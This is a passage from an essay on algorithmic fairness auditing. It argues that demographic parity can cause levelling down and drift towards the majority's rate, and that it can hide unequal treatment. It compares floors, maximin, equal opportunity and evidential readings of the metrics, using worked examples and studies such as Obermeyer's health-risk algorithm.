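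The argument depends on the principle that an outcome can't be better in any respect unless it is better for somebody. Nils Holtug, among others, has defended this principle in some form, but Larry Temkin rejects it. An afterlife in which sinners fare better than saints seems worse in one respect than an afterlife in which people get what they deserve, even if nobody would be better off in the second one. If desert can matter without benefiting anybody, perhaps equality can too.

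Temkin thinks equality is one value among several, so he isn't recommending that anybody be blinded. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, describe his view, and G. A. Cohen's, as an account of what justice is before any compromise with other values. This seems a good defence of equality as a value, but a much weaker defence of parity as a constraint on software. A program that has to satisfy parity doesn't weigh it against kindness or welfare, and usually the only other factor is accuracy.

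Another reply is that making the better-off group worse off can help the worse-off group in ways that the measured outcome leaves out. Taking away an entrenched privilege may change how the groups deal with each other or force reform. If a hospital abolishes a fast lane for its directors' families, other patients' waits may barely change at first, but the directors now have a reason to fix the queue. Strictly speaking, these cases aren't levelling down, because somebody benefits in the end. The benefits are also only predicted and may not happen. Doctors who start distrusting group A won't trust group B more as a result, although patients in group A might complain and be listened to.

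O'Neill, in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that discussions of the levelling-down objection involve misconceptions, and wants egalitarians to explain the different ways in which inequality can be bad. Auditors would benefit from doing the same. A gap might matter because it stigmatizes one group, because it gives the other group power, or because it results from wrongful treatment. If the wrongful treatment is what matters, levelling down isn't an improvement even in one respect, since the original wrong remains and there are now more victims. But then the objection is to the wrongful treatment rather than to the difference in rates.

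### Why software lowers the better rate

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) brought this debate to computer science in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They argue that levelling down is common because the field defines its task as reducing the gaps between groups while preserving as much of the original system's accuracy as possible. They use the term broadly, for methods that make every group worse off or that bring better-performing groups down towards the worst-off.

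A made-up example shows why aiming for accuracy leads in this direction. A model estimates each patient's chance of needing care, and a programme admits everyone above 50%, the cutoff that produces the fewest errors. It admits 600 of the 1,000 patients in group A and 400 of the 1,000 in group B. In group B, the 100 patients just below the cutoff have an average chance of 46%, and the 100 below them average 38%. In group A, the 100 patients just above the cutoff average 54%, and the 100 above them average 62%.

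Admitting the first 100 extra patients from group B adds 8 errors, because 54 of them don't need care, whereas leaving them out would have been a mistake for 46. The next 100 add 24 errors (62 minus 38). Turning patients away from group A costs the same: 8 errors for the first 100 and 24 for the next. The programme's options are then:

| Admitted from group A | Admitted from group B | Extra errors |
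|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 | 32 |
| 500 | 500 | 16 |
| 400 | 400 | 32 |
| 600 | 500 | 8 |

Admitting 500 patients from each group is the most accurate of the three options that satisfy parity. The first few changes in either group reduce accuracy only slightly because they affect borderline patients, so small changes to both groups reduce it less than a large change to one. Group A therefore loses 100 places, although nobody intended that.

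Whether that is objectionable depends on the number of places. If the programme has exactly 1,000 places, group B can gain places only if group A loses them, and moving 100 places is redistribution rather than levelling down. If the programme could have admitted more people, the outcome in the last row of the table is better for group A, no worse for group B, and more accurate, but it fails demographic parity.

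Mittelstadt and colleagues tried three open-source toolkits, Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 and AutoGluon-Fair, and found levelling down in ordinary use. Their data came from Adult, a set of American census records that researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and German Credit, which sorts borrowers into good and bad risks. These demonstrations show that levelling down happens in practice, but they give little idea of its size because the results are in charts, without a list of the rates before and after. The AutoGluon-Fair results come from the model's training data, so they may not hold for new people. It is also unclear which dataset the researchers used for AI Fairness 360, since they name German Credit in the text but Adult in the chart's caption.

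### Drift towards the majority

In the example above, the groups were equal in size. When group sizes differ, the larger group has more influence on the common rate.

Suppose that a population has 800 people in a majority and 200 in a minority, that 30% of the majority and 60% of the minority have the property a model is trying to predict, and that the model could identify them perfectly. Demographic parity requires it to select the same share of both groups. It makes the fewest errors by selecting 30% of each, the majority's rate, which makes it wrong about 60 people, all of them in the minority. If it selects 60%, it is wrong about 240 people, all in the majority. If it selects 45%, it is wrong about 120 people in the majority and 30 in the minority, for a total of 150.

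Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version of this. If one group makes up a share ½ + δ of the training data, where δ is positive, and the learner may violate parity by at most ε, then

|group's selection rate − majority's base rate| ≤ ε × (1 + 1/(2δ))

for every group. (This is the form for a yes-or-no decision.) With an 80% majority, δ is 0.3, so a tolerance of ε = 0.03 keeps every group's rate within eight percentage points of the majority's base rate. At exact parity, every group gets the majority's rate. The proof assumes that a person's features and group completely determine the right answer, or else that the features satisfy a fairly strong independence condition, so in practice it describes a tendency.

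The tendency was strong in their experiments. They trained neural networks with and without a parity penalty on Adult and on COMPAS, a set of criminal records for predicting who will reoffend, after sampling each so that one group made up 80% of it. The majority was men in Adult and non-Caucasian defendants in COMPAS. Converted into favourable predictions, meaning a high income or no reoffending, the results were:

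| | Majority, before and after | Minority, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 26.0% → 25.0% | 7.7% → 22.7% | 85.1% → 83.2% |
| COMPAS | 46.0% → 46.3% | 74.7% → 49.0% | 68.0% → 66.8% |

(For Adult, the published table numbers the groups without naming them, but the higher incomes and the drift both fit men as the majority.)

On Adult, the penalty looks like a success because women's rate almost triples and men's hardly moves. On COMPAS, the same method is a clear case of levelling down, since it takes a favourable prediction away from about a quarter of the Caucasian defendants and gives the other defendants almost nothing. An auditor who saw only the gap and the accuracy would miss this difference, because the gap fell from 18.3 points to 2.3 on Adult and from 28.7 to 2.7 on COMPAS, and accuracy fell by less than two points on both.

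As a remedy, Lei and colleagues suggest training the model against the worst-case mix of group sizes within some distance of the real one. This moves the common rate away from the majority's and towards the middle. On COMPAS, the favourable rates rise to about 62% for both groups. On Adult, they fall to about 16%, so women lose roughly half of what they had gained and men lose nine percentage points. The remedy corrects for the majority's influence, as intended, but it isn't a way to raise anyone's rate.

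The drift could also matter to a hospital that trains a model jointly with others. Lei and colleagues simulated four institutions, three with mostly men and one with mostly women, that build a shared model without pooling their data. Under a parity penalty, the institution with mostly women would have done better alone. The shared model was 74.8% accurate there, while a parity-constrained model trained only on that institution's data was 79.0% accurate.

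### Levelling down outside the toolkits

Advertising provides the best evidence that this happens in real systems. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a platform that has to show valuable ads, such as job offers, to men and women equally. In the simulation, when other advertisers competed much harder for women's attention, the platform did best by showing fewer of these ads to men and no more to women. Requiring the platform to keep total impressions the same prevented this.

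Meta changed how it delivers ads after a legal settlement that set targets for reducing disparities but no minimum number of impressions. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), outside researchers ran their own ads and found that the new system reduced disparities by the settlement's measures. But it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

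Related criteria have the same problem. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examined equalized odds, which requires groups to have equal selection rates among people who have the relevant property and equal rates among those who lack it. A standard method adjusts each group's cut-off after training. It can't give any group a better combination of the two rates than the hardest group to predict can reach, so it makes the other groups' results worse. In the study, every subgroup lost a similar amount of accuracy, which is worse than levelling down as philosophers define it because the worst-off lost too.

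One response is to forbid such losses. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) uses a "no-harm" criterion, under which the intervention may not raise any group's risk of error. This would have ruled out the COMPAS result if the researchers had applied it to favourable predictions. However, the criterion doesn't address shared injustice, because it takes the existing system as its baseline. A hospital that dismisses 60% of both groups and changes nothing has harmed nobody by this standard. The criterion also protects unjust advantages, since a group that gets more than its fair share can't lose any of the excess.

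### Floors and maximin

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with minimum rate constraints. For each group,

P(outcome | group) ≥ t

where the outcome is a benefit and t is a floor that somebody has to choose. For a harm, the floor becomes a ceiling. The same idea works for other measures, such as the share of sick patients whom a test detects. They call this "levelling up", because a group below the floor has to rise and no group has to fall.

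They accept that this reduces accuracy. In the care example, a floor of 60% means admitting 600 from each group, which produces 32 extra errors, twice as many as parity at 500. With a floor of 50%, the programme makes only 8 extra errors. It admits 600 from group A and 500 from group B, the same number from group B as under parity. Providing the 100 additional places may be a greater burden than the extra errors.

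Maximin is another alternative. It chooses whichever option is best for the worst-off, and is best known from John Rawls's principle that social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Suppose that a hospital can reach one of three outcomes, which differ in the share of patients whom doctors treat fairly:

| Treated fairly in A and B | Exact parity | Floor of 60% | Lower rate, for maximin |
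|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 40% | Passes | Fails | 40% |
| 90% and 70% | Fails | Passes | 70% |
| 75% and 75% | Passes | Passes | 75% |

The first and third outcomes satisfy exact parity equally well. If the third is out of reach, parity ranks 40% for everybody above an outcome that is at least 30 points better for both groups. That choice would be hard to defend to the patients.

Maximin ranks all three outcomes and puts 75% and 75% first, which is more controversial than it looks. If each group has 1,000 patients, moving from the second outcome to the third means doctors treat 50 more people fairly in group B and 150 fewer in group A. If group A has 9,000 patients, they treat 1,350 fewer fairly in that group. Under maximin, the third outcome is still better. The floor doesn't require the change, since both outcomes satisfy it, but 100% and 60% would also satisfy it, and many people would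 regard that as serious discrimination.

Maximin also requires more information than equality or a floor. Hertweck and colleagues point out that an auditor can check those two from the actual figures, but has to compare the actual outcome with the other feasible outcomes to check maximin. A hospital at 40% and 40% would satisfy maximin if it could do no better. Without evidence about the alternatives, an auditor can report the lower rate but can't say whether the hospital has maximized it.

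Floors derive from sufficientarianism, the view that justice requires each person to have enough. In Harry Frankfurt's well-known example, ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, but only forty units exist. Equal shares give everyone four units and everyone dies, while unequal shares could save eight people. The example is persuasive against strict equality, but it also shows that sufficientarianism doesn't by itself determine who the eight should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that when there isn't enough for everyone, the view needs a further principle to decide between bringing as many people as possible up to the threshold and reducing the total shortfall. It also needs one for dividing any surplus.

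### What a group comparison is for

Hertweck and colleagues offer an explanation of why demographic parity misses injustice that all groups share, and why it might still be worth checking. Theories of distributive justice mostly set out what each individual should get, and no real institution achieves this perfectly. On their account, we should therefore measure both how far an institution falls short of the ideal and whether its shortfalls affect some groups more than others. Metrics such as demographic parity are meant to measure the second.

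In one of their examples, which is almost exactly the case Andrews and colleagues have in mind, only 1% of a population has enough of some good, but the share is the same in each group. This distribution is far from just, even though it fails every group equally. In a contrasting example, a teacher gives a C to every student from a small group who deserves a B, and grades everyone else correctly. The overall figures may look fine because so few students are affected, and only comparing the groups exposes the bias.

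This seems the best way to understand the objection. Neither equal rates nor a high average establishes justice, and an auditor who gave up group comparisons would miss the case of the teacher. Ideally, no patient has a dismissive note without good reason. An auditor can first measure how far the notes fall short of that ideal, and then ask whom the failures affect.

Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't remove the risk of levelling down, because an institution can still equalize its failures across groups by adding more of them. They therefore allow a minimum rate constraint as another way to serve the second purpose. Someone who thinks it is enough to keep failures rare in every group can use a minimum rate, while someone who thinks a gap between 90% and 70% is itself a sign of injustice should keep comparing the groups' rates. They reasonably leave that choice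 open, since it depends on what caused the gap.

They also show that a floor can fail when it applies to a group's average. If 95% of a group have slightly too little food to survive and the other 5% have far more than they need, the average can be above the survival threshold while nearly all of the group starves. The floor should therefore apply to the share of people who have enough. In an audit of medical notes, this means counting the patients whose records meet the standard instead of averaging the number of dismissive words. Maximin has a similar weakness when it uses group averages, because the worst-off people may belong to a group that does well on average. Hertweck and colleagues suggest looking at the worst-off 5% of individuals instead.

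### Reporting the rates and choosing a floor

An auditor should report each group's rate beside the gap, because both hospitals at the start of this section have a ratio of 1, but only one has rates of 60% and 60%. When an institution has changed its system to reduce a gap, the report should give each group's rate before and after the change, since that is the only way to tell the Adult result from the COMPAS one. It is also useful to report how many people received the outcome, because a fall in the total is often the first sign that an institution has closed a gap by withdrawing a benefit. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* also recommends naming the worst-off subgroup and reporting how often its identity changes when researchers repeat the training with different random starting points. If it changes often, a remedy for this year's worst-off subgroup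 may be responding to random variation.

The choice of floor has to be justified separately. A floor of 60% fair treatment would let a hospital treat 400 of every 1,000 patients unfairly, so it can't be a definition of fairness, though it might be a reasonable target for next year at a hospital that is now at 40%. Measurement error is another reason to accept less than 100%. If a word search wrongly flags 5% of the patients whom doctors treated fairly, even a faultless hospital will score 95% and would miss a higher floor because of the search's errors. For a scarce benefit such as a place in a care programme, the floor has to reflect how many people need a place and how many the programme could provide.

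Whatever the reason, the auditor should state it and set the floor before looking at the results. Otherwise it is easy to choose a floor that the institution happens to pass.

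## When equal rates hide unequal treatment

A hospital can publish each group's outcome rate, keep every rate above a minimum, and still treat one group worse than another. This is possible because an outcome rate measures what share of a group an institution selected, not whether it selected the right people.

The hypothetical care programme has this problem. It admits 200 of the 1,000 patients in each group, so its rate ratio is 1. But 250 patients in group A need the programme, compared with 500 in group B, and the picture changes once need comes in:

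| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted, of patients who need the programme | 175 of 250 (70%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| In need but left out | 75 | 350 |
| Admitted, of patients who don't need it | 25 of 750 (3.3%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| In need, of patients admitted | 175 of 200 (87.5%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |

A patient who needs care is more than twice as likely to get it in group A as in group B. This case seems more damaging to demographic parity than the shared injustice Andrews and colleagues describe, because the criterion is meant to compare groups. If a hospital mistreats everybody equally, a parity check at least correctly shows that neither group is worse off than the other, but here it misses a large difference.

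### Checking who needed the programme

Two other metrics show the difference. Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced in 2016, requires equal outcome rates among the people who have the relevant property, in this case need. The programme fails this test because its rates are 70% and 30%. It also fails predictive parity, which requires an equal share of correct decisions among the people selected, because its shares are 87.5% and 75%.

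Group B does badly partly because the programme selects less accurately there, but mostly because it has too few places. If all 200 places in each group went to patients in need, the programme would meet 80% of the need in group A but only 40% in group B. Group B would need at least 350 places to match group A's current 70%, so better selection can't close the gap while both groups get 200.

The gap doesn't prove that anybody applied a double standard. Suppose the programme has an accurate score for each patient's chance of needing care. In group A, 200 patients have an 87.5% chance and the other 800 have about a 9% chance. In group B, 200 have a 75% chance and the other 800 have about a 44% chance. If the programme applies the same rule to everyone and admits those above 50%, it gets the figures in the table.

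This is an example of infra-marginality, where error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group as well as on the cut-off. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that infra-marginality makes differences in error rates a poor test for discrimination. They generally prefer to treat people with similar risks similarly, even if the groups' error rates then differ.

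That is a good reason not to accuse the programme's staff of anything yet, but it doesn't show that group B is treated fairly. The score gives almost no useful information about 800 patients in group B, 350 of whom need care. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves point out that a lender can discriminate by scoring people on their neighbourhood while ignoring their income and credit history, which hides the creditworthy applicants in poor areas. An auditor should therefore find out why the score is so much less informative for group B. For example, doctors might have ordered fewer tests for those patients.

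Equal opportunity also depends on the records of need. If the records included only 300 of the 500 patients in need in group B, and those 300 included the 150 whom the programme admitted, the measured share of need met would be 50% instead of 30%.

Comparing outcome rates only among people with a given property assumes that they all have an equal claim to the outcome, and that nobody else's claim matters for the comparison. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, call this property a "claim differentiator" and treat choosing it as a moral decision. Need is an obvious choice for a care programme. For university places, people disagree about whether the claim should rest on past grades, future success or something else.

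### Satisfying parity with the wrong people

The care programme at least chose better than chance in both groups. An institution can satisfy demographic parity without even doing that.

Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, gives the example of a college that selects White applicants accurately and Black applicants at random. To illustrate, suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, half of whom would graduate if admitted, and the college admits 200 from each. It admits 180 future graduates from the White applicants, but only about 100 from the Black applicants because it chooses them at random. Both groups have a 20% admission rate, but among applicants who would graduate, White applicants have a 36% chance of getting in and Black applicants have a 20% chance.

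Equal rates can hide unequal treatment even when nobody intends it. If a model has plenty of data about one group and little about the other, its selections from the second may be close to random. Ignoring group membership can also cause the problem. Dwork and colleagues imagine a group whose most talented students go into science and engineering while the less talented go into finance, and a wider population where the reverse is true. An organisation that doesn't know this and looks for talent among people with a background in economics will pick some of the weakest candidates from the group and some of the strongest from everywhere else.

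The unequal treatment can also be deliberate. Dwork and colleagues describe a "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which a decision-maker prejudiced against a group selects its unqualified members, waits for them to fail, and uses their failures to justify later discrimination. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) notes that choosing the group's members at random can be enough to create the bad record. In the college example, about 90% of the White students and 50% of the Black students would graduate, although the two groups of applicants were equally able.

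Testing for predictive parity would expose that gap, but a prejudiced reader could take it as proof that Black applicants are weaker. Refuting this would require knowing how the rejected applicants would have done, which the college never finds out. A model trained on the college's records could also wrongly rate Black applicants as weaker, without any malice.

Another trick is to offer something to people who are unlikely to take it up. Suppose a company shows an advertisement for apprenticeships to 1,000 men and 1,000 women. It picks men who have been searching for work, 10% of whom apply, and women who already have good jobs, 1% of whom apply. The two groups see the advertisement at the same rate, but the company gets 100 applications from men and 10 from women. Dwork and colleagues call this subset targeting. Like the subgroup disparities that cancel out in an average, it works because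 parity between whole groups doesn't ensure parity between their subgroups.

*Machine learning fairness notions* says that people can game several fairness metrics in such ways, but that demographic parity is particularly easy to game, because any 200 members of a group will satisfy it.

### Why the metrics conflict

A system usually cannot satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds, which extends equal opportunity to the people who lack the property. This is a problem for an auditor who has seen these cases and might want to require both.

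A group's outcome rate is

outcome rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

where p is the base rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the outcome rate among people who have the property, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the outcome rate among people who don't. For group A in the care programme, this is 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.033 × 0.75, and for group B it is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5. Both come to 0.2.

Now suppose that TPR and FPR are the same for both groups, as equalized odds requires. Subtracting one group's outcome rate from the other's gives

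difference in outcome rates = (p for group A − p for group B) × (TPR − FPR)

Demographic parity requires the left side to be zero, so one of the factors on the right must be zero. Either the groups have equal base rates, or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, people who have the property are no more likely to be selected than people who don't, so the decision carries no information about it.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, prove this and illustrate it with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applicants. A third of its 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, compared with a tenth of its 2,000 young workers. Each row below is a possible way to preselect them, with the figure for experienced workers first:

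| | Preselected, of those who would repay | Preselected, of those who wouldn't | Outcome rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% |
| Equalized odds | 70% and 70% | 30% and 30% | 43% and 34% |
| Parity, with equal opportunity | 70% and 70% | 10% and 26% | 30% and 30% |
| Parity, with equal false positive rates | 45% and 80% | 30% and 30% | 35% and 35% |

Only the lottery satisfies all the criteria. The third row shows that an institution can combine demographic parity with equal opportunity alone, but it has to select some people who lack the property to equalise the rates. If the care programme met 70% of need in both groups and kept parity, it would have to admit at least 350 patients from each, and 175 of those from group A wouldn't need care.

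Relaxing demographic parity slightly doesn't help much. Suppose the programme met 70% of need in both groups, satisfied equalized odds, and aimed for a rate ratio of only 0.8. By the formula, it would have to admit at least 30% of the patients who don't need care, or 375 people, compared with 75 now.

Predictive parity conflicts with the other criteria too. If two groups of 1,000 patients have the same admission rate and, as predictive parity requires, the same share of admissions that are correct, they have the same number of correct admissions. When twice as many patients in one group need admission, the share of those patients who are admitted is half as large as in the other group.

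An auditor who wants both parity and equalized odds should begin with the base rates. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking them before relying on a parity result, because outcome rates can be equal when error rates are not, and vice versa. If the base rates differ, the auditor has to decide which mistakes matter most. For a care programme, leaving out a sick patient is probably worse than admitting a healthy one, which favours equal opportunity. If the decision is whom to investigate for fraud, false accusations may matter more. The alternative is to change whatever makes the base rates differ, but auditors can rarely do that.

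Base rates are often unrecorded, especially where an institution learns the truth only about the people it selects. It could estimate them by also assessing a small random sample of the people it rejects. If doctors examined 100 patients from each group whom the care programme had turned away, they would find about 9 in need in group A and 44 in group B, a difference that the outcome rates cannot show.

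### The same decision with different consequences

All of these metrics count decisions. Baumann and colleagues object that standard metrics leave out how decisions affect people, and so treat a favourable decision as worth the same to everyone. They suggest assigning a value to each combination of a decision and the truth about the person, such as a loan to somebody who will repay it, and comparing the groups' averages. The values could also differ by group. A place in the care programme is worth less to patients who live two hours away, and if most of them belong to group B, equal admission rates overstate how much that group benefits.

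The same lending decision can help one person and harm another. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modelled this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, when most research on fairness metrics ignored what happened after the decision. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after a default. The bank lends to the people most likely to repay, and the model measures the resulting change in the disadvantaged group's average score.

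Suppose that repaying a loan adds 75 points and defaulting takes away 150, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The disadvantaged group has 1,000 members. Of these, 200 have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 have a 70% chance and 600 have a 50% chance. The effect on the group depends on how far down the list the bank goes:

| Share of the group who get a loan | Change in the group's average score |
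|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 |
| 40% | +12 |
| 60% | +4.5 |
| 80% | −3 |

If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it will lend only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying, who make up 20% of this group. Demographic parity with a group in which 40% of people receive loans would help this group. Parity at 60% would leave it worse off than if the bank had maximised its profit, and parity at 80% would lower its average score.

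Liu and colleagues proved that parity can in this way raise a group's scores, lower them or leave them unchanged. By contrast, a profit-maximising bank doesn't lower them as long as it is more cautious about lending than borrowers should be about borrowing. The danger is greatest when the disadvantaged group is small, because the common rate is then close to the larger group's. Equal opportunity can also cause harm, and in some settings it makes the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without a constraint, which parity never does.

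These results are sometimes a reason to doubt the bank's estimates rather than the criterion. If the 600 people with the lowest estimates really had a 70% chance of repaying, lending to 80% of the group would raise its average score by 15 points. Liu and colleagues show more generally that parity is more likely to help when the bank underestimates a group. They also assume that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged on average, and they model only one round of lending, so their results leave out much of what a person might lose by never getting a loan.

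In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study lending when applicants return. They compare policies that give fairness more or less weight, judging each by the population it creates, and find that a fairer policy can end up better for the lender as well. If the policy never lowers any group's acceptance rate, this can happen when lending to disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point makes them less costly to the lender next time than refusing them would. Under demographic parity, which can lower the advantaged group's acceptance rate, the lender's gain on one group must also exceed its loss on the other.

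However, Valdrighi and colleagues warn against assuming that people are better off because the lender is. If the lender measures its success by accuracy, it isn't penalized for correctly refusing somebody, so its figures will improve when applicants fall so far into debt that refusing them is obviously right.

An institution can also choose how severe the consequences are. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who decide whether to comply with a rule, such as paying their taxes, before an algorithm classifies them. They call the difference between what a person gets from a favourable and an unfavourable decision the stakes. A person complies if

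cost of complying ≤ stakes × (TPR − FPR)

so higher stakes raise the base rate of compliance. This offers a way around the conflict between metrics, because an institution can equalise the base rates by setting different stakes for each group.

In one of their examples, compliance costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 in group X and 1 in group Y. Suppose that the algorithm gives a favourable decision to 80% of people who comply and 30% of those who don't, in both groups:

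| | Group X, stakes of 2 | Group Y, stakes of 2 | Group Y, stakes of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 84% | 50% | 84% |
| Get a favourable decision | 72% | 55% | 72% |
| Complied, of those with a favourable decision | 93% | 73% | 93% |

When the stakes for group Y are 4, the groups match on demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, so an auditor who checked all three would find nothing wrong. But if the stakes are fines, group Y's are twice as large, including for the one in five compliant people who are fined by mistake.

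Penn and Patty don't recommend this. They show that when one group faces higher costs throughout, as in this example, an informative algorithm can satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity only if the stakes are unequal. Unequal stakes aren't always unjust, since means-tested benefits and income-based fines also attach different consequences to the same decision. The model doesn't apply to medical need or past crimes, which people can't change in response to the algorithm. Still, an auditor should look at the size of the fines, loans or sentences as well as how many people receive them.

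### Parity as evidence

Fleisher thinks much of the trouble comes from treating fairness metrics as definitions. He argues that no metric is necessary or sufficient for fairness, and that we should treat satisfying or violating one as evidence, which other facts can outweigh or explain away. His main examples are equal false positive rates and calibration, which requires a given risk score to mean the same thing in every group. He intends the account to cover the other metrics too.

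An example from the philosopher Brian Hedden shows that a fair procedure can violate a fairness metric. Forty people each receive a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads. They then go at random into two rooms of 20. In one room, 12 people happen to have coins that favour heads, and in the other, 10 do. Somebody who uses the labels to predict the likelier result for each coin will predict heads for 60% of the first room and 50% of the second. These predictions violate demographic parity even though nobody has treated anyone unfairly.

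A gap in outcome rates can be evidence of unfairness, just as fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence against a suspect even though murderers can wear gloves and innocent people can touch knives. The strength of this evidence depends on the context, so Fleisher recommends working out which moral principles apply and what is known about the situation, then asking what results a fair system would produce. Results that are surprising given that expectation deserve investigation.

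If the two groups in the care programme have similar needs, we would expect a fair programme to admit them at equal rates, so equal rates count somewhat in its favour. Once an auditor learns that group B has twice the need, equal rates are surprising from a programme that is supposed to admit people by need, so they count against it.

On this account, Andrews and colleagues' objection goes too far if they mean that parity provides no evidence about justice. A gap in outcome rates can be a good reason to suspect injustice, and it is often the only one available at first.

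The disadvantage of treating rates as evidence is that there is no set threshold for passing. Two auditors with different beliefs about the groups can draw opposite conclusions from the same gap, and an institution can nearly always offer an innocent explanation. Fleisher accepts that the strength of the evidence depends on background knowledge. It is therefore important for auditors to state what they expect, and why, before they see the rates.

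### When the measure becomes a target

Treating parity as evidence also explains why enforcing it can be a mistake, since changing the evidence doesn't necessarily change what it was evidence of. Fleisher calls this "news management" and compares it to a joke in a Terry Pratchett novel about people who reshape skulls with a hammer, on the theory that bumps on the head reveal a person's character. Even if the bumps did reveal character, reshaping the skull wouldn't change it.

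This is close to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose that 50 of 100 hospitals are fair, and that 45 of the fair ones and 10 of the unfair ones have equal outcome rates. A hospital that passes a parity check then has an 82% chance of being fair (45 of 55). If a regulator starts to punish unequal rates, and 35 more of the unfair hospitals adjust their admissions to pass without fixing anything else, the chance falls to 50% (45 of 90). That is the same as the share of all hospitals that are fair, so the check no longer helps to identify them, even though every hospital reports its figures honestly.

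Dwork and colleagues mention a case that apparently occurs in hiring, where auditors check that certain firms interview enough minority candidates, and the firms take less care to invite the best of them. The number of interviews might once have been a sign of whether a firm took minority candidates seriously. Similarly, software that a vendor has built to pass the four-fifths test would pass whether or not it chose well within each group.

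Switching to another metric doesn't solve this. The lender who scores people by neighbourhood can satisfy calibration if the groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood. The care programme could satisfy equal opportunity without admitting anybody new. It would only have to record 214 patients in group B as needing care, since 150 is 70% of 214. Gaming equal opportunity at least takes more effort than gaming parity, because somebody has to find people in need or falsify the records.

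Institutions can still try to close a gap, but Fleisher's condition is that the change should address the cause of the unfairness. If group B's patients get few places because their doctors rarely refer them, changing how doctors make referrals would meet that condition, but admitting arbitrary patients until the rates match would not. An auditor can tell the two apart by checking something the programme wasn't trying to improve, such as how many of a random sample of patients it turned away needed care.

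## Whether the rates should be equal

An auditor who finds a gap in outcome rates has to decide whether the rates should be equal. In the hypothetical care programme, they probably shouldn't be. Each group has 1,000 patients, and 250 in group A and 500 in group B need a place, but the programme has only 400 places. If it could identify all 750 patients in need and chose 400 of them by lottery, each would have a 53% chance of getting in. About 133 patients from group A and 267 from group B would get places, so the outcome rates would be 13.3% and 26.7%, and the rate ratio would be 0.5.

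The lottery is a fair response to need, but it fails demographic parity and falls far short of the four-fifths threshold. To reach a ratio of 0.8 while still admitting only patients in need, the programme would have to move about 45 places from group B to group A. It would then admit 71% of group A's patients in need and 44% of group B's.

Equity in the health researchers' sense therefore produces equal outcome rates only when the groups have equal need, and enforcing parity on this programme would make it less equitable.

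### Spending as a stand-in for illness

A real programme had much the same problem. American health systems buy software that selects patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* and found that it predicted the cost of a patient's care, not how ill the patient was. Spending is a convenient substitute for illness because the figures are widely available and need no cleaning, as Obermeyer told Scientific American in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. But Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally ill White patients.

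The software therefore gave Black patients scores that were too low for how sick they were. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the software automatically identified patients in the 97th percentile and above for the programme, and flagged those from the 55th to the 96th for a possible place, depending on their doctor's input. Among patients with scores in the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

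Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help" from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures must be the share of helped patients who are Black, though they are easily misread as the share of Black patients who get help. The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, so 46.5% of the Black patients would be about 2,830 people, more than the roughly 1,490 in the top 3% of the whole sample.

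These figures allow a rough parity check, assuming that the software identifies 3% of the sample in both cases:

| | Original software | Disparity removed |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of the patients identified | 17.7% | 46.5% |
| Outcome rate, Black patients | 4.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome rate, White patients | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Rate ratio | 0.65 | 0.16 |

The biased software selected Black patients at a higher rate than White patients. It would therefore have failed a parity check for favouring Black patients, even though it was selecting too few of them, and enforcing parity would have made the injustice worse. The corrected selection is much further from parity. This case is better evidence against parity as a general target than any invented example, because a real auditor could have made the mistake with real data.

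The 46.5% figure is still an estimate of what fairness requires, and it depends on how one measures need. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, a key assumption of such programmes is that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit the most. If some patients are too ill for extra help to make a difference, the right share could be higher or lower.

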